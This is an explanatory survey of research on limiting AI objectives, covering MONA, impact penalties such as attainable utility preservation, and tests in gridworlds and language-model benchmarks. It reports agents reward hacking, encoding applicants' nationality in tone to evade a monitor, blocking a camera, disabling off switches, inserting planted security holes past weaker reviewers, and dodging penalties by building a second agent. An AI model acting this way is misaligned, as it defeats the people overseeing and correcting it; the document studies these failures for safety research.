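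With several quantities, the target range becomes a region in several dimensions. The agent then needs one more reference policy than there are quantities, to mark out what it can achieve. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent will meet any target within the area marked out by those policies, provided its model of the world is correct. The proof covers finite tasks in which no state recurs.

Filling the cauldron is easy for such an agent. Its target could be at least a 95% chance of a full cauldron and at most a 1% chance of a flood. Once it is 99% confident that the cauldron is full, it has met the first condition and has no reason to seize the waterworks. Even an agent that starts with only a minimum, as a satisficer does, can acquire a maximum later, because its target range may shrink as it moves from state to state.

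However, the guarantee applies to averages. The agent with a target of 4 to 6 paperclips may end up with 8 half the time and 2 the other half. A tiny chance of a vast number of paperclips can also average 5, so the target alone does not rule out a small chance that the agent builds a maximiser.

Dima and colleagues therefore use the freedom in step 2 to favour safer actions. One of their criteria, *disordering potential*, is the highest entropy the agent could give to the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause chaos. If the agent's last move is a choice between four actions that each lead to a different end state, the disordering potential is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Preferring actions with a low potential would keep the agent away from positions of great power, whatever it intended to do with them.

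Minimising this number would also be extreme optimisation, because a frozen world might get the safest score. Dima and colleagues suggest combining several criteria and choosing an action at random, with safer actions more likely to be picked. They compare this with quantilizers, which also choose at random, and argue that a random action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This is plausible when most adequate actions are harmless, but if the target is ambitious, the only adequate actions might be dangerous.

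### Limits on how far ahead an agent looks

Designers can also limit the period over which an objective counts results. The usual method in reinforcement learning is *discounting*, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99 per day, a reward a year away counts for about 2.6% of its value, and one ten years away for about 10⁻¹⁶ of its value.

This discount makes distant rewards negligible if each day's reward has an upper limit. Without a limit, a large enough future reward outweighs the discount. Taking over the world to make 10⁶⁰ widgets in ten years would be worth about 10⁴⁴ widgets today, far more than 10,000 made immediately.

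A fixed horizon avoids this, because nothing after it counts towards the goal. A broom whose goal covers only the next hour gains nothing from a plan that takes a decade. But it also has no reason to avoid damage that appears later, so it might empty the town's reservoir to make sure its cauldron is full. A very capable agent could also do a lot of harm in an hour. Many useful tasks, such as developing a medicine, need plans that extend over years.

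Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to combine a short horizon with useful long-term work. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximises

reward now + γ × (next reward) + γ² × (the one after) + …

MONA replaces all the later terms with a judgement made at once:

reward now + approval now

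The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. An agent can learn to take a first step towards a distant goal, but only if the overseer can see why that step is useful. Training does not reward it for a strange first move that helps ten steps later in a way nobody foresaw.

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, where an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focused on hacks that need several steps, because early steps can undermine the checks on later ones. They proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for example by misleading the overseer.

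### What happened when Google DeepMind tried it

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. They used the same rewards for both and changed only how far ahead each method optimised.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rewarded tests for being correct but did not check whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the training ten times with each method.

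In the second setting, the agent handled invented loan applications. It had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues set up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while a positive cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

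Agents trained in the ordinary way learned to hide the applicant's nationality in their tone. The data was rigged so that the correct decision was to accept Welsh applicants. One agent described a teacher's finances favourably when the applicant was Welsh, but stressed how little money was left over when an applicant with identical finances was English. The monitor detected almost none of this, and penalties averaged less than 0.002 out of 1. When Farquhar and colleagues swapped only the nationalities, these agents' performance dropped sharply. The MONA agents' performance hardly changed, and they scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

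The monitor may not have taught the ordinary agents to hide what they were doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its signal so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agents still hid it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The third setting was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned 1 point, each move subtracted 0.01, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera's view, then pushed both boxes into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in a single box, as intended.

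Farquhar and colleagues also used this setting to test what happens when approval is unreliable. When they added random errors to the approval signal, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the task less reliably. Looking a few steps further restored its performance, and even with large errors, some planning horizons were long enough for the task but too short for the trick with the camera. Outside a toy world, designers would have to find such a horizon without knowing what trick they needed to prevent.

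Approval works only if the overseer bases it on a prediction of how a plan will turn out. In another version of the loan task, approval for each rewritten application depended on what a fixed copy of the model decided. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy's decisions, and nationality affected those decisions again. An overseer who waits to see a plan's result before approving it can therefore bring back the problem MONA was meant to solve.

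The method does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, for example, the agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for an overseer to judge, which could severely restrict a very capable agent.

MONA also keeps an agent from learning good plans that people cannot recognise in advance. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that experts at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A MONA agent would have had little chance of learning it. Farquhar and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that the systems of the time were too weak to justify this loss, and recommended MONA for future systems whose plans people could no longer evaluate. Even then, MONA would remove only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates for long-term scheming. A model that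 acquired long-term goals elsewhere in its training could still pursue them.

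## How can "change little else" be written into an objective?

An agent whose goal has an end point can still do damage on the way there. A broom that stops when the cauldron is full could still flood a valley to fill it. Designers can try to prevent this with an impact penalty, which lowers the agent's score the more it changes the world. This saves them from listing everything of value, but they still have to define change and choose a baseline to measure it against.

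### A task score minus a penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the idea its basic form:

U = u − μR

Here u is the task score, R measures the agent's impact on the world, and μ is the weight given to that impact. The same R could in principle work with any task, such as filtering spam or making paperclips.

The task score u needs an upper limit. Suppose u counts paperclips without limit and taking over the world would yield 10⁶⁰ of them. With μ at 1, the penalty would deter the agent only if the impact R were also around 10⁶⁰. Now suppose u can never exceed 1, and doing nothing gives a u and an R of zero. The agent will act only if u − μR is at least zero, so it will never choose a plan with an R above 1/μ, which is 0.01 if μ is 100. Armstrong and Levinstein also want a near-maximum score to be fairly easy to get, so that the agent gains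 little by accepting more impact.

Choosing μ is harder. Designers could start with μ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe. The designers might lower μ a million times without any effect, and the next reduction might make the agent dangerous before it has ever been useful. There may even be no safe value, because the mere news that an AI had done something could affect economic policy or later research.

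Some later designs rank the two aims instead of weighing them against each other. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), the agent first minimises its impact penalty, then pursues its task only in ways that keep the penalty at that minimum. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes an earlier method that puts the task first. The agent then reduces side effects as far as it can without losing more than a fixed amount of task performance.

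### Which changes should count?

Every action moves atoms, and the effects spread indefinitely, so R cannot simply measure physical change. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats an example in which an AI works out that its actions have pushed the Earth slightly to one side, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison.

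Armstrong and Levinstein's first proposal is to describe the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing many of them. If X is the event that the AI is on, and V is one complete list of values for all these facts, then

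R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|

where the maximum is over all possible lists. The AI estimates both probabilities itself. If the only fact were whether share prices rise, and the AI changed the chance from 50% to 51%, R would be 0.01.

This formula can miss large changes when there are many facts, because any one complete list is then extremely unlikely. Suppose the facts are 1,000 fair coins and the AI raises each coin's chance of heads to 90%. The most likely list, all heads, has a probability of only about 10⁻⁴⁶, so R is almost zero although the AI has affected every coin. Comparing the coins one at a time would show that each coin's probability of heads had changed by 0.4. R also cannot exceed 1 under this formula, so μ must be larger than the highest task score, or the penalty may fail to deter even the largest change.

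Armstrong and Levinstein suggest two other measures:

- **Importance:** take a large set of utility functions and find the biggest difference that the AI's being on makes to the expected value of any of them.
- **Detectability:** work out how much evidence from the future an ideal observer would need to tell, at odds of ten to one, whether the AI had been on. The less evidence the observer needs, the greater the impact.

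KL divergence does not work here because the event X is certain in one distribution and impossible in the other, so the divergence is infinite whatever the AI does.

All these measures use probabilities because chaotic systems magnify small causes. An AI might swing a very close election by serving a voter apricots instead of biscuits. Armstrong and Levinstein would not count this as high impact, because the AI could not have predicted it. Arbital's *Low impact* warns that ignoring unpredictable effects could be dangerous, since an AI might think it acceptable to release a poison as long as it did not know who would be hurt.

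A penalty on all change also penalises the change people asked for. One solution is to weight the penalty so that the agent still does the task but avoids needless damage. For example, the reward for making an omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through a vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

Armstrong and Levinstein describe a more elaborate solution, in which two AIs, Alice and Bob, aim a laser at an asteroid heading for the Earth. Alice calculates one coordinate and Bob the other. Each AI's objective counts only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so a correct coordinate has little impact. Both AIs are in fact on, so the laser hits. The scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is running.

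### Compared with what?

An impact penalty measures change against a chosen state of the world, called the baseline. Three baselines are common, and the example of a robot working beside a conveyor belt shows what can go wrong with each.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. Suppose the belt is carrying a vase to a customer, who will take it home. That would change the world from its starting state, so the robot can reduce its penalty by taking the vase off the belt before the customer gets it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) calls this *interference*, using the example of a belt that carries sushi to a hungry diner.

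The second baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine the signal that turns on the AI passing through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Their baseline is what would happen if the gas blocked the signal. Later researchers use a simpler version in which the agent is on but does nothing from the start. The customer would have received the vase anyway, so the robot no longer has a reason to interfere.

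Now suppose there is no customer and the vase will fall off the end of the belt and break. The robot gets 50 points for lifting it off, then loses 1 point for each step in which the vase is intact but would otherwise have been broken. It ends with 32 points if it keeps the vase safe for 18 such steps, but with 48 if it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks after two. Krakovna and colleagues call undoing the rescue in this way *offsetting*. Arbital gives a more alarming example, in which an AI cures cancer and then keeps the world's annual death statistics where they would have been without the cure.

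The third baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did up to the latest step and then done nothing. With this baseline, the robot receives a penalty only once for rescuing the vase, when it lifts the vase off the belt. At the next step, doing nothing would leave the vase safe, so the robot has no reason to put it back.

This baseline can miss delayed harm. Suppose the robot moves a vase from a shelf to the belt to make room. The vase is still intact, so the penalty is small. By the time the vase reaches the end of the belt, it would break even if the robot did nothing at that step, so the robot gets no penalty for the breakage.

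| Baseline | Situation | What the robot has a reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A customer is waiting for the vase | Keep the vase from the customer |
| Agent never acted | The robot has rescued the vase | Put the vase back so that it breaks |
| Agent did nothing at this step | The shelf is in the way | Move the vase to the belt and let it break |

The usual remedy for delayed harm is an *inaction rollout*, a prediction of what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. The robot compares two rollouts, one starting after its action and one starting after a step of inaction. The vase breaks in the first but not in the second, so the robot receives a penalty for the breakage when it puts the vase on the belt.

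Rollouts can penalise an agent for setting harm in motion without giving it a reason to prevent that harm. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that has to open a door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the agent's next actions are compared with doing nothing, which would now lead to a broken vase, so it gains nothing by closing the door.

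An agent should therefore undo some of its actions but not others. Closing the door prevents harm that was not part of the task, while putting the vase back on the belt undoes the task itself. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues preferred the third baseline because it prevents offsetting. By 2020 they recommended the second, combined with a reward for every step in which the task remains done. If the robot gets 3 points for each step in which the vase is safe and loses 1 for differing from the baseline, it gains 2 points a step by leaving the vase alone.

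It can also be unclear what doing nothing means. On a winding road, a self-driving car that does nothing will crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car makes no difference, so the car receives no penalty for it. A baseline such as "follow the road" would fix this, but designers would need a different one for each kind of task.

Chance causes another problem for the second baseline. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not interfere when that happens, but it should not break the vase itself the other nine times. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the agent should compare the world with what would have happened if chance events had turned out the same way. A simulator can calculate this, but an agent in the real world usually cannot.

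### Counting the states an agent can no longer reach

After choosing a baseline, designers still have to measure how far the world is from it. The methods that followed Armstrong and Levinstein's mostly measure this distance by what the agent could still do, rather than by a list of facts about the world.

An early version asked only whether the agent could get back to the baseline. Let Reach(s, x) be the agent's ability to get from state s to state x:

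Reach(s, x) = the highest possible average of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps the journey takes and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, only the chance of ever arriving matters. *Unreachability* is then 1 − Reach(s, s′), where s is the current state and s′ is the baseline. Its drawback is that any irreversible action gets the maximum penalty of 1, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. An agent that has to do something irreversible therefore has no reason to avoid further damage.

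*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced to solve this problem, takes every possible state into account:

d(s; s′) = (1 / |S|) × Σ max(Reach(s′, x) − Reach(s, x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x, and |S| is the number of states. For each x, the formula compares how easily the agent could reach x from the baseline and from the current state. It counts any loss, ignores any gain and averages the results over all states. The agent's total score is its task score minus β × d, where β is a weight like μ.

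We can work this out by hand in a very small grid world. Four squares in a row are numbered 1 to 4. A robot starts on square 1 and a box starts on square 2. The robot can move left, move right or do nothing. If it moves right into the box, it pushes the box one square to the right, unless the box is on square 4. It cannot pull the box or pass it.

The robot is always to the left of the box, so there are six states. From the start it can reach all of them. After one push it can reach only five, since the box can never return to square 2. After two pushes the box is stuck on square 4 and only three states remain, one for each square the robot can occupy. Nothing moves by itself in this world, so the starting state is also the state in which the robot never acted. With γ at 1, the penalties are:

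| What the robot does | States it can still reach | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| One push | 5 | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| Two pushes | 3 | 1 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

Suppose the robot earns 1 point for clearing square 2 and an extra 0.1 for a second push, which adds some minor convenience. With β at 1, the robot scores 0 for one push and 0.1 for two under the unreachability penalty, so it pushes twice and jams the box against the end. Under relative reachability, it scores 0.83 for one push and 0.60 for two, so it stops after the first.

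The exact calculation becomes impractical in larger worlds because it needs the reachability of every state from every other. The formula also gives all states equal weight, although people care about some far more than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a smaller set of representative states and learning the weights from human feedback.

### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed *attainable utility preservation* (AUP) in *Conservative Agency*. They assume that designers will often get an objective wrong and correct it later. The correction is useless if the agent has already broken something that the right objective requires. Nobody knows in advance what the right objective is, but an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

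The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function Rᵢ. The agent never actually pursues these goals. It only estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the highest total discounted reward it could get under goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty for an action is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

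and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s), where Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the task reward and λ is the weight. Doubling all the auxiliary rewards doubles both sums, so dividing by Scale ensures that their units do not matter. The vertical bars take absolute values, so a gain in ability counts as much as a loss. The formula uses the third baseline, doing nothing at this step.

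In the same row of squares, the three auxiliary goals are to keep the box on square 2, on square 3 and on square 4. Each goal gives 1 point for every step the box is on its square, starting with the state the robot's action leads to. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a goal that the robot satisfies from the first step onwards is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points. The goal is worth 9 points if the robot needs one more step to satisfy it, and 8.1 if it needs two more.

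| Auxiliary goal | Best total if the robot first does nothing | Best total if it first pushes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box on square 2 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Box on square 3 | 9 | 10 | +1 |
| Box on square 4 | 8.1 | 9 | +0.9 |

The penalty for the first push is 10 + 1 + 0.9 = 11.9. The scale is 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1, so the scaled penalty is 11.9 ÷ 27.1 = 0.44. For the second push, the three changes are 0, −10 and +1. Their absolute values add up to 11 and the scale is 19, so the scaled penalty is 11 ÷ 19 = 0.58. With λ at 1 and the same task as before, the robot gets 1 − 0.44 = 0.56 for one push and 1.1 − (0.44 + 0.58) = 0.08 for two, so it again stops after the first.

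The result depends on the auxiliary goals. If the only one were to keep the box on square 4, each push would have a scaled penalty of just 0.11, and jamming the box would be penalised no more than clearing square 2. But the designers do not have to choose the goals carefully. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and this usually prevented side effects in small grid worlds.

Dividing by Scale carries its own risk, because if doing nothing would leave the agent unable to achieve anything, Scale is close to zero and the penalty becomes enormous. According to Arbital, Yudkowsky was alarmed to see an impact penalty with this flaw on a whiteboard. An agent with such a penalty would spend all its effort reducing already tiny chances of a vast penalty. Turner and colleagues require Scale to be positive, and they also let designers divide by the penalty for some mild action instead.

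Newer methods still build on AUP. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the estimates of best possible reward with any suitable scoring function, and adjusts λ while the agent runs instead of fixing it in advance.

### Leaving the world fit for the next task

Relative reachability and AUP rest on intuitions about what a side effect is. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive a penalty from the simpler idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. If the agent breaks a vase while crossing a room, it cannot later put flowers in that vase.

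The *future-task method* adds a reward for leaving later tasks possible. Each future task i is to reach some goal state, and the agent does not know which task will come next. In the basic version, the extra reward in state s is

r(s) = β × D × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. Krakovna and colleagues make it equal for all states. Vᵢ(s) is the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent would need to reach the goal of task i from s. β is the importance of future tasks. D is 1 if the current task has ended. Otherwise, D is 1 − γ, which in this method is the chance that the current task ends at any given step.

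This version encourages interference. Once a diner has eaten the sushi, no future task can involve it, so the agent has a reason to take the sushi away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary reference agent that follows a default policy, such as doing nothing, from the start of the current task. When the future task begins, both agents head for its goal, and whichever gets there first waits for the other. The value of the task becomes

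Vᵢ(s, s′) = the average of γ^max(N, N′)

where s′ is the reference agent's state and N′ is the number of steps it needs. If the sushi is gone in the reference agent's world, that agent can never complete a task involving it, so the real agent gets no reward for saving it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a world without chance, no policy earns more of this extra reward than the default policy, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

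In such a world the method also creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the never-acted baseline. The row of squares confirms this. With γ at 0.9, β at 1 and the current task over, the robot's extra reward is 0.82 if it did nothing, 0.65 after one push and 0.37 after two. The pushes therefore lower its reward by 0.17 and 0.45. Relative reachability with the same discount gives penalties of exactly 0.17 and 0.45. (With γ at 1, the second penalty was 0.50, because the lost states then counted fully however far away they were.)

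### Which penalties discourage gaining power?

An agent that fills the planet with paperclips does far more harm than one that breaks a vase. To prevent the greater harm, a penalty has to discourage the agent from gaining control, and the measures differ most on this point.

Suppose a technician is about to switch off the robot in the row of squares, and the robot can block the switch. Doing nothing would leave it unable to reach any of the six states, while blocking the switch would keep all six reachable. Relative reachability counts only losses, so across these six states the penalty for blocking the switch is zero. AUP also counts gains, and blocking the switch raises the totals for the three auxiliary goals from zero to 10, 9 and 8.1. The penalty is therefore 27.1 before scaling, more than twice the penalty for the first push.

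Turner and colleagues chose to penalise gains for this reason. People might welcome an agent that became better at pursuing the right objective, but they also need to be able to correct it, and an agent that avoids being switched off is harder to correct.

Even AUP needs rollouts to work properly here. Suppose shutdown is two steps away. After one step of inaction, the agent could still disable the switch, so if disabling it now is compared only with waiting one step, the agent seems to gain almost no ability. In Turner and colleagues' example, where the one auxiliary goal is to stay on, the penalty is then 1. Comparing with shutdown itself would give a penalty of 250, at the discount of 0.996 used in their experiments.

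| Measure | What it counts as impact | Does it penalise gaining power? |
|---|---|---|
| Billions of facts | Changes in the probabilities of those facts | Only if gaining power disturbs them |
| Unreachability | Difficulty of getting back to the baseline | Only if gaining power makes the baseline harder to reach |
| Relative reachability | States that are harder to reach | Usually not |
| AUP | Any change in the ability to pursue other goals | Yes |
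| Future tasks, with a reference agent | Later tasks that are harder than they would have been by default | No |

Krakovna and colleagues tried the first two baselines in a small grid world where the agent could disable its own off switch. The unreachability penalty stopped the agent from disabling the switch with either baseline, but the relative reachability penalty did so only when the baseline was the starting state.

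The basic future-task method, which has no reference agent, rewards gaining power, because an agent that can reach more states more quickly can complete more tasks.

Whether to penalise gains is a separate choice from whether to measure reachability or reward. Krakovna and colleagues point out that relative reachability could penalise gains too, if designers replaced max(…, 0) with the absolute difference. Penalising gains makes the agent less useful, since a lot of helpful work makes new things possible. In the row of squares, 1.9 of the 11.9 points in AUP's penalty for the first push came from bringing the box closer to squares 3 and 4, which harmed nobody.

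Relative reachability, AUP and the future-task method all measure the agent's own options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* notes this of the last two. Using these methods to protect people assumes that keeping the agent's options open also keeps people's options open. This is plausible for a vase that both might use, but less so for a garden that the agent can poison but never enter. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes basing an AI's objective on people's power instead. The AI's designers would then have to decide how to compare one person's power with another's, which AUP avoids by measuring only the agent's options.

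## Do penalties on impact work, and how do they fail?

Impact penalties have reduced side effects in most of the small worlds where researchers have tried them, often with little loss in task performance. A 2026 method adapts the idea to language models and can keep their violation rate close to a chosen target. These methods offer little protection against a very capable agent, which could get round most versions of the penalty by building a second agent.

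### From a box in a corner to the Game of Life

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of test worlds on grids of at most ten squares by ten. In one, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. A box stands in the way. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays forever, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. A second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms of the time for a million steps each. Both learned to collect the visible points regardless of whether the box could be moved back, which was expected because neither had a mechanism for detecting this.

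Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in this world and four others when they introduced it. The agent got 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 points on a hidden score if it caused the side effect.

| What the agent should not do | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jam a box into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bump into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
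| Disable its off switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescue a vase, then put it back to break | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stop a pallet from reaching a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

AUP's perfect record came from an agent that had an exact model of each world and could plan nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error, without a model, disabled the off switch. AUP's auxiliary goals were random, and in the box world five of them were enough. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains as well as losses.

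In these tests the designers chose beforehand which side effect mattered. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) describes a way to rely less on that choice. The experimenters reveal a "true" objective at the tenth step and score how well the agent can still pursue it.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) offered a much harder test, based on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. Simple patterns in this game can develop chaotically. A SafeLife agent earns points for tasks such as building grey patterns or removing red cells. Fragile green patterns lie in its path but don't count towards the task score. Wainwright and Eckersley thought that AUP and relative reachability needed more research before they could cope with worlds this large.

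In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) did this with a single auxiliary goal. They let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress each view of the grid into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number high. The agent practised this goal for a million steps, then learned the real task for 3.9 million more while the penalty's weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. They scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have looked if the agent had left them alone. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

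| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns (easy version) | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance. AUP reduced it in only one of the four tasks. In two others AUP earned more reward, perhaps because the penalty happened to guide the agent's learning.

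Turner and colleagues tested agents mainly on the same grids the agents had trained on, eight per task, and AUP's performance depended on which eight were used. In a separate test of the easy task with a new grid every time, AUP still caused fewer side effects than the unpenalised agent. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked poorly, unlike in the small grids, and nobody knew why. The penalty also affects only the behaviour an agent ends up with, so the agent can still break things while it learns. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) called the early results promising for some kinds of side effect but thought important problems remained unsolved.

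### Adjusting the weight during use

AUP needs a learned value function for every auxiliary goal and a weight chosen in advance. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati remove both requirements with their method, *calibrated collective oversight*.

1. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a usefulness score U. One of the actions is a cautious default, such as doing nothing.
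2. Several overseers, for instance smaller language models, also score every action.
3. The penalty Δ for an action is the sum, over all overseers, of the difference between its score and the default's score.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest U − λΔ.
5. After the action, the system receives a loss ℓ between 0 (no violation) and 1, and updates the weight:

λ(new) = λ + η × (ℓ − α)

Here α is the violation rate the designers will tolerate and η sets the size of each adjustment. If α is 0.1 and η is 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.27 and a clean action lowers it by 0.03. Nine clean actions cancel one violation, so λ settles only when about one action in ten is a violation.

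The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After n actions,

average loss = α + (λ(now) − λ(start)) / (η × n)

Above some weight λ̄, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness and the agent always takes the default. If the default never causes a loss, λ can rise at most one adjustment past λ̄, which gives

average loss ≤ α + [(λ̄ − λ(start)) / η + 1] / n

Suppose λ̄ is 3, λ starts at 0 and η is 0.3. After 300 actions, the average loss can exceed the target by at most 11/300, or about 3.7 percentage points, and this limit keeps shrinking as the agent takes more actions. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

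The proof assumes that the default is always harmless, so it doesn't cover the self-driving car that crashes if it does nothing. It also assumes that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the default, that there are finitely many situations and actions, and that somebody observes each loss. Random errors in the observed losses average out and delays matter little, but if a judge consistently overlooks one kind of violation, the guarantee fails for that kind.

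Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough patch, a medium one and a minimal one, which served as the default. With probability one half, it received secret instructions to include a security hole in the thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch, each seeing only four random files from the rest of the code.

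| Method | Patches deployed with a security hole | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method tracks its targets well, but the reviewers seem to have contributed less than the table implies. Ignoring them and choosing at random, with a 9% chance of taking the thorough patch and the minimal patch otherwise, would also deploy a security hole in about 5% of cases and would solve about 13.5% of the problems. The reviewers therefore added less than one percentage point to the share of problems solved. A repeat with GPT-5.4 models also suggests this, since a single reviewer with a 5% target still gave a violation rate of 7.1%, compared with 4.7% for ten. The updates to λ can hold down the violation rate even when the reviews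 contain little information.

The formula may be part of the cause. Δ counts differences in either direction, so a patch that every reviewer considers much safer than the default gets the same penalty as one they consider much more dangerous.

In text adventures from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels unethical choices, reducing violations lowered the agent's score more in some games than in others. With a target of 15%, violations in one game fell from 21.5% to 12.7% and the score hardly changed. In another game, a target of 10% reduced violations from 30% to 8.2%, but the agent kept only 76% of its score.

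Overman and Bayati also compared their method, which adjusts the weight, with AUP at a fixed weight. An agent crossed a grid where animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. In sample runs of 70 steps, the fixed weight led to harm scores of 88 in summer and 19 in winter, while the adjustable weight led to 61 and 55. Overman and Bayati consider the extra winter harm acceptable because the agent stopped standing still for no reason and explored almost twice as many squares. Total harm across the two seasons was still slightly higher with the adjustable weight, at 116 against 107.

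The method is least suited to the disasters that motivated impact penalties. It learns from violations, and each action without one makes the agent a little less cautious, until another violation occurs. That is tolerable for software bugs, but not for a disaster that can happen only once. Overman and Bayati acknowledge this and recommend also monitoring individual actions for rare catastrophes.

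### Measuring and blocking side effects in language models

Most other work on language-model agents does not change the agent's objective. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly tested whether agents recognise or take risky actions. ToolEmu, for example, has a language model imitate the agent's tools, so that a reckless command does no damage. Other systems restrict the agent from outside. Progent gives each tool call only the permissions it needs, and POLAR blocks actions that are hard to reverse. POLAR resembles the reachability penalties, but it blocks such actions instead of penalising them.

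*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents will give up to avoid a side effect that their goal does not mention. Nine language models drove tractors to collect a harvest. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it with no penalty or swerve around it, which usually took 2 units of fuel from a tank of about 200. Hitting a rock damaged the tractor, and all nine models avoided nearly all the rocks, so they understood the controls.

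When the instructions listed moral conduct among the things that counted, five of the six reasoning models killed fewer than 6% of the animals. Without that instruction, all six killed more than 84%. Even with it, adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised the share Claude Sonnet 5 killed from 3% to 18%. The models evidently rank killing a pig as worse than flattening a hay bale, but that ranking did not reliably restrain them when the stated goal left out moral conduct.

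### Building a second agent

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an agent for changing what it could itself achieve. The agent can therefore avoid the penalty by leaving its own abilities unchanged and building a machine that gains power in its place.

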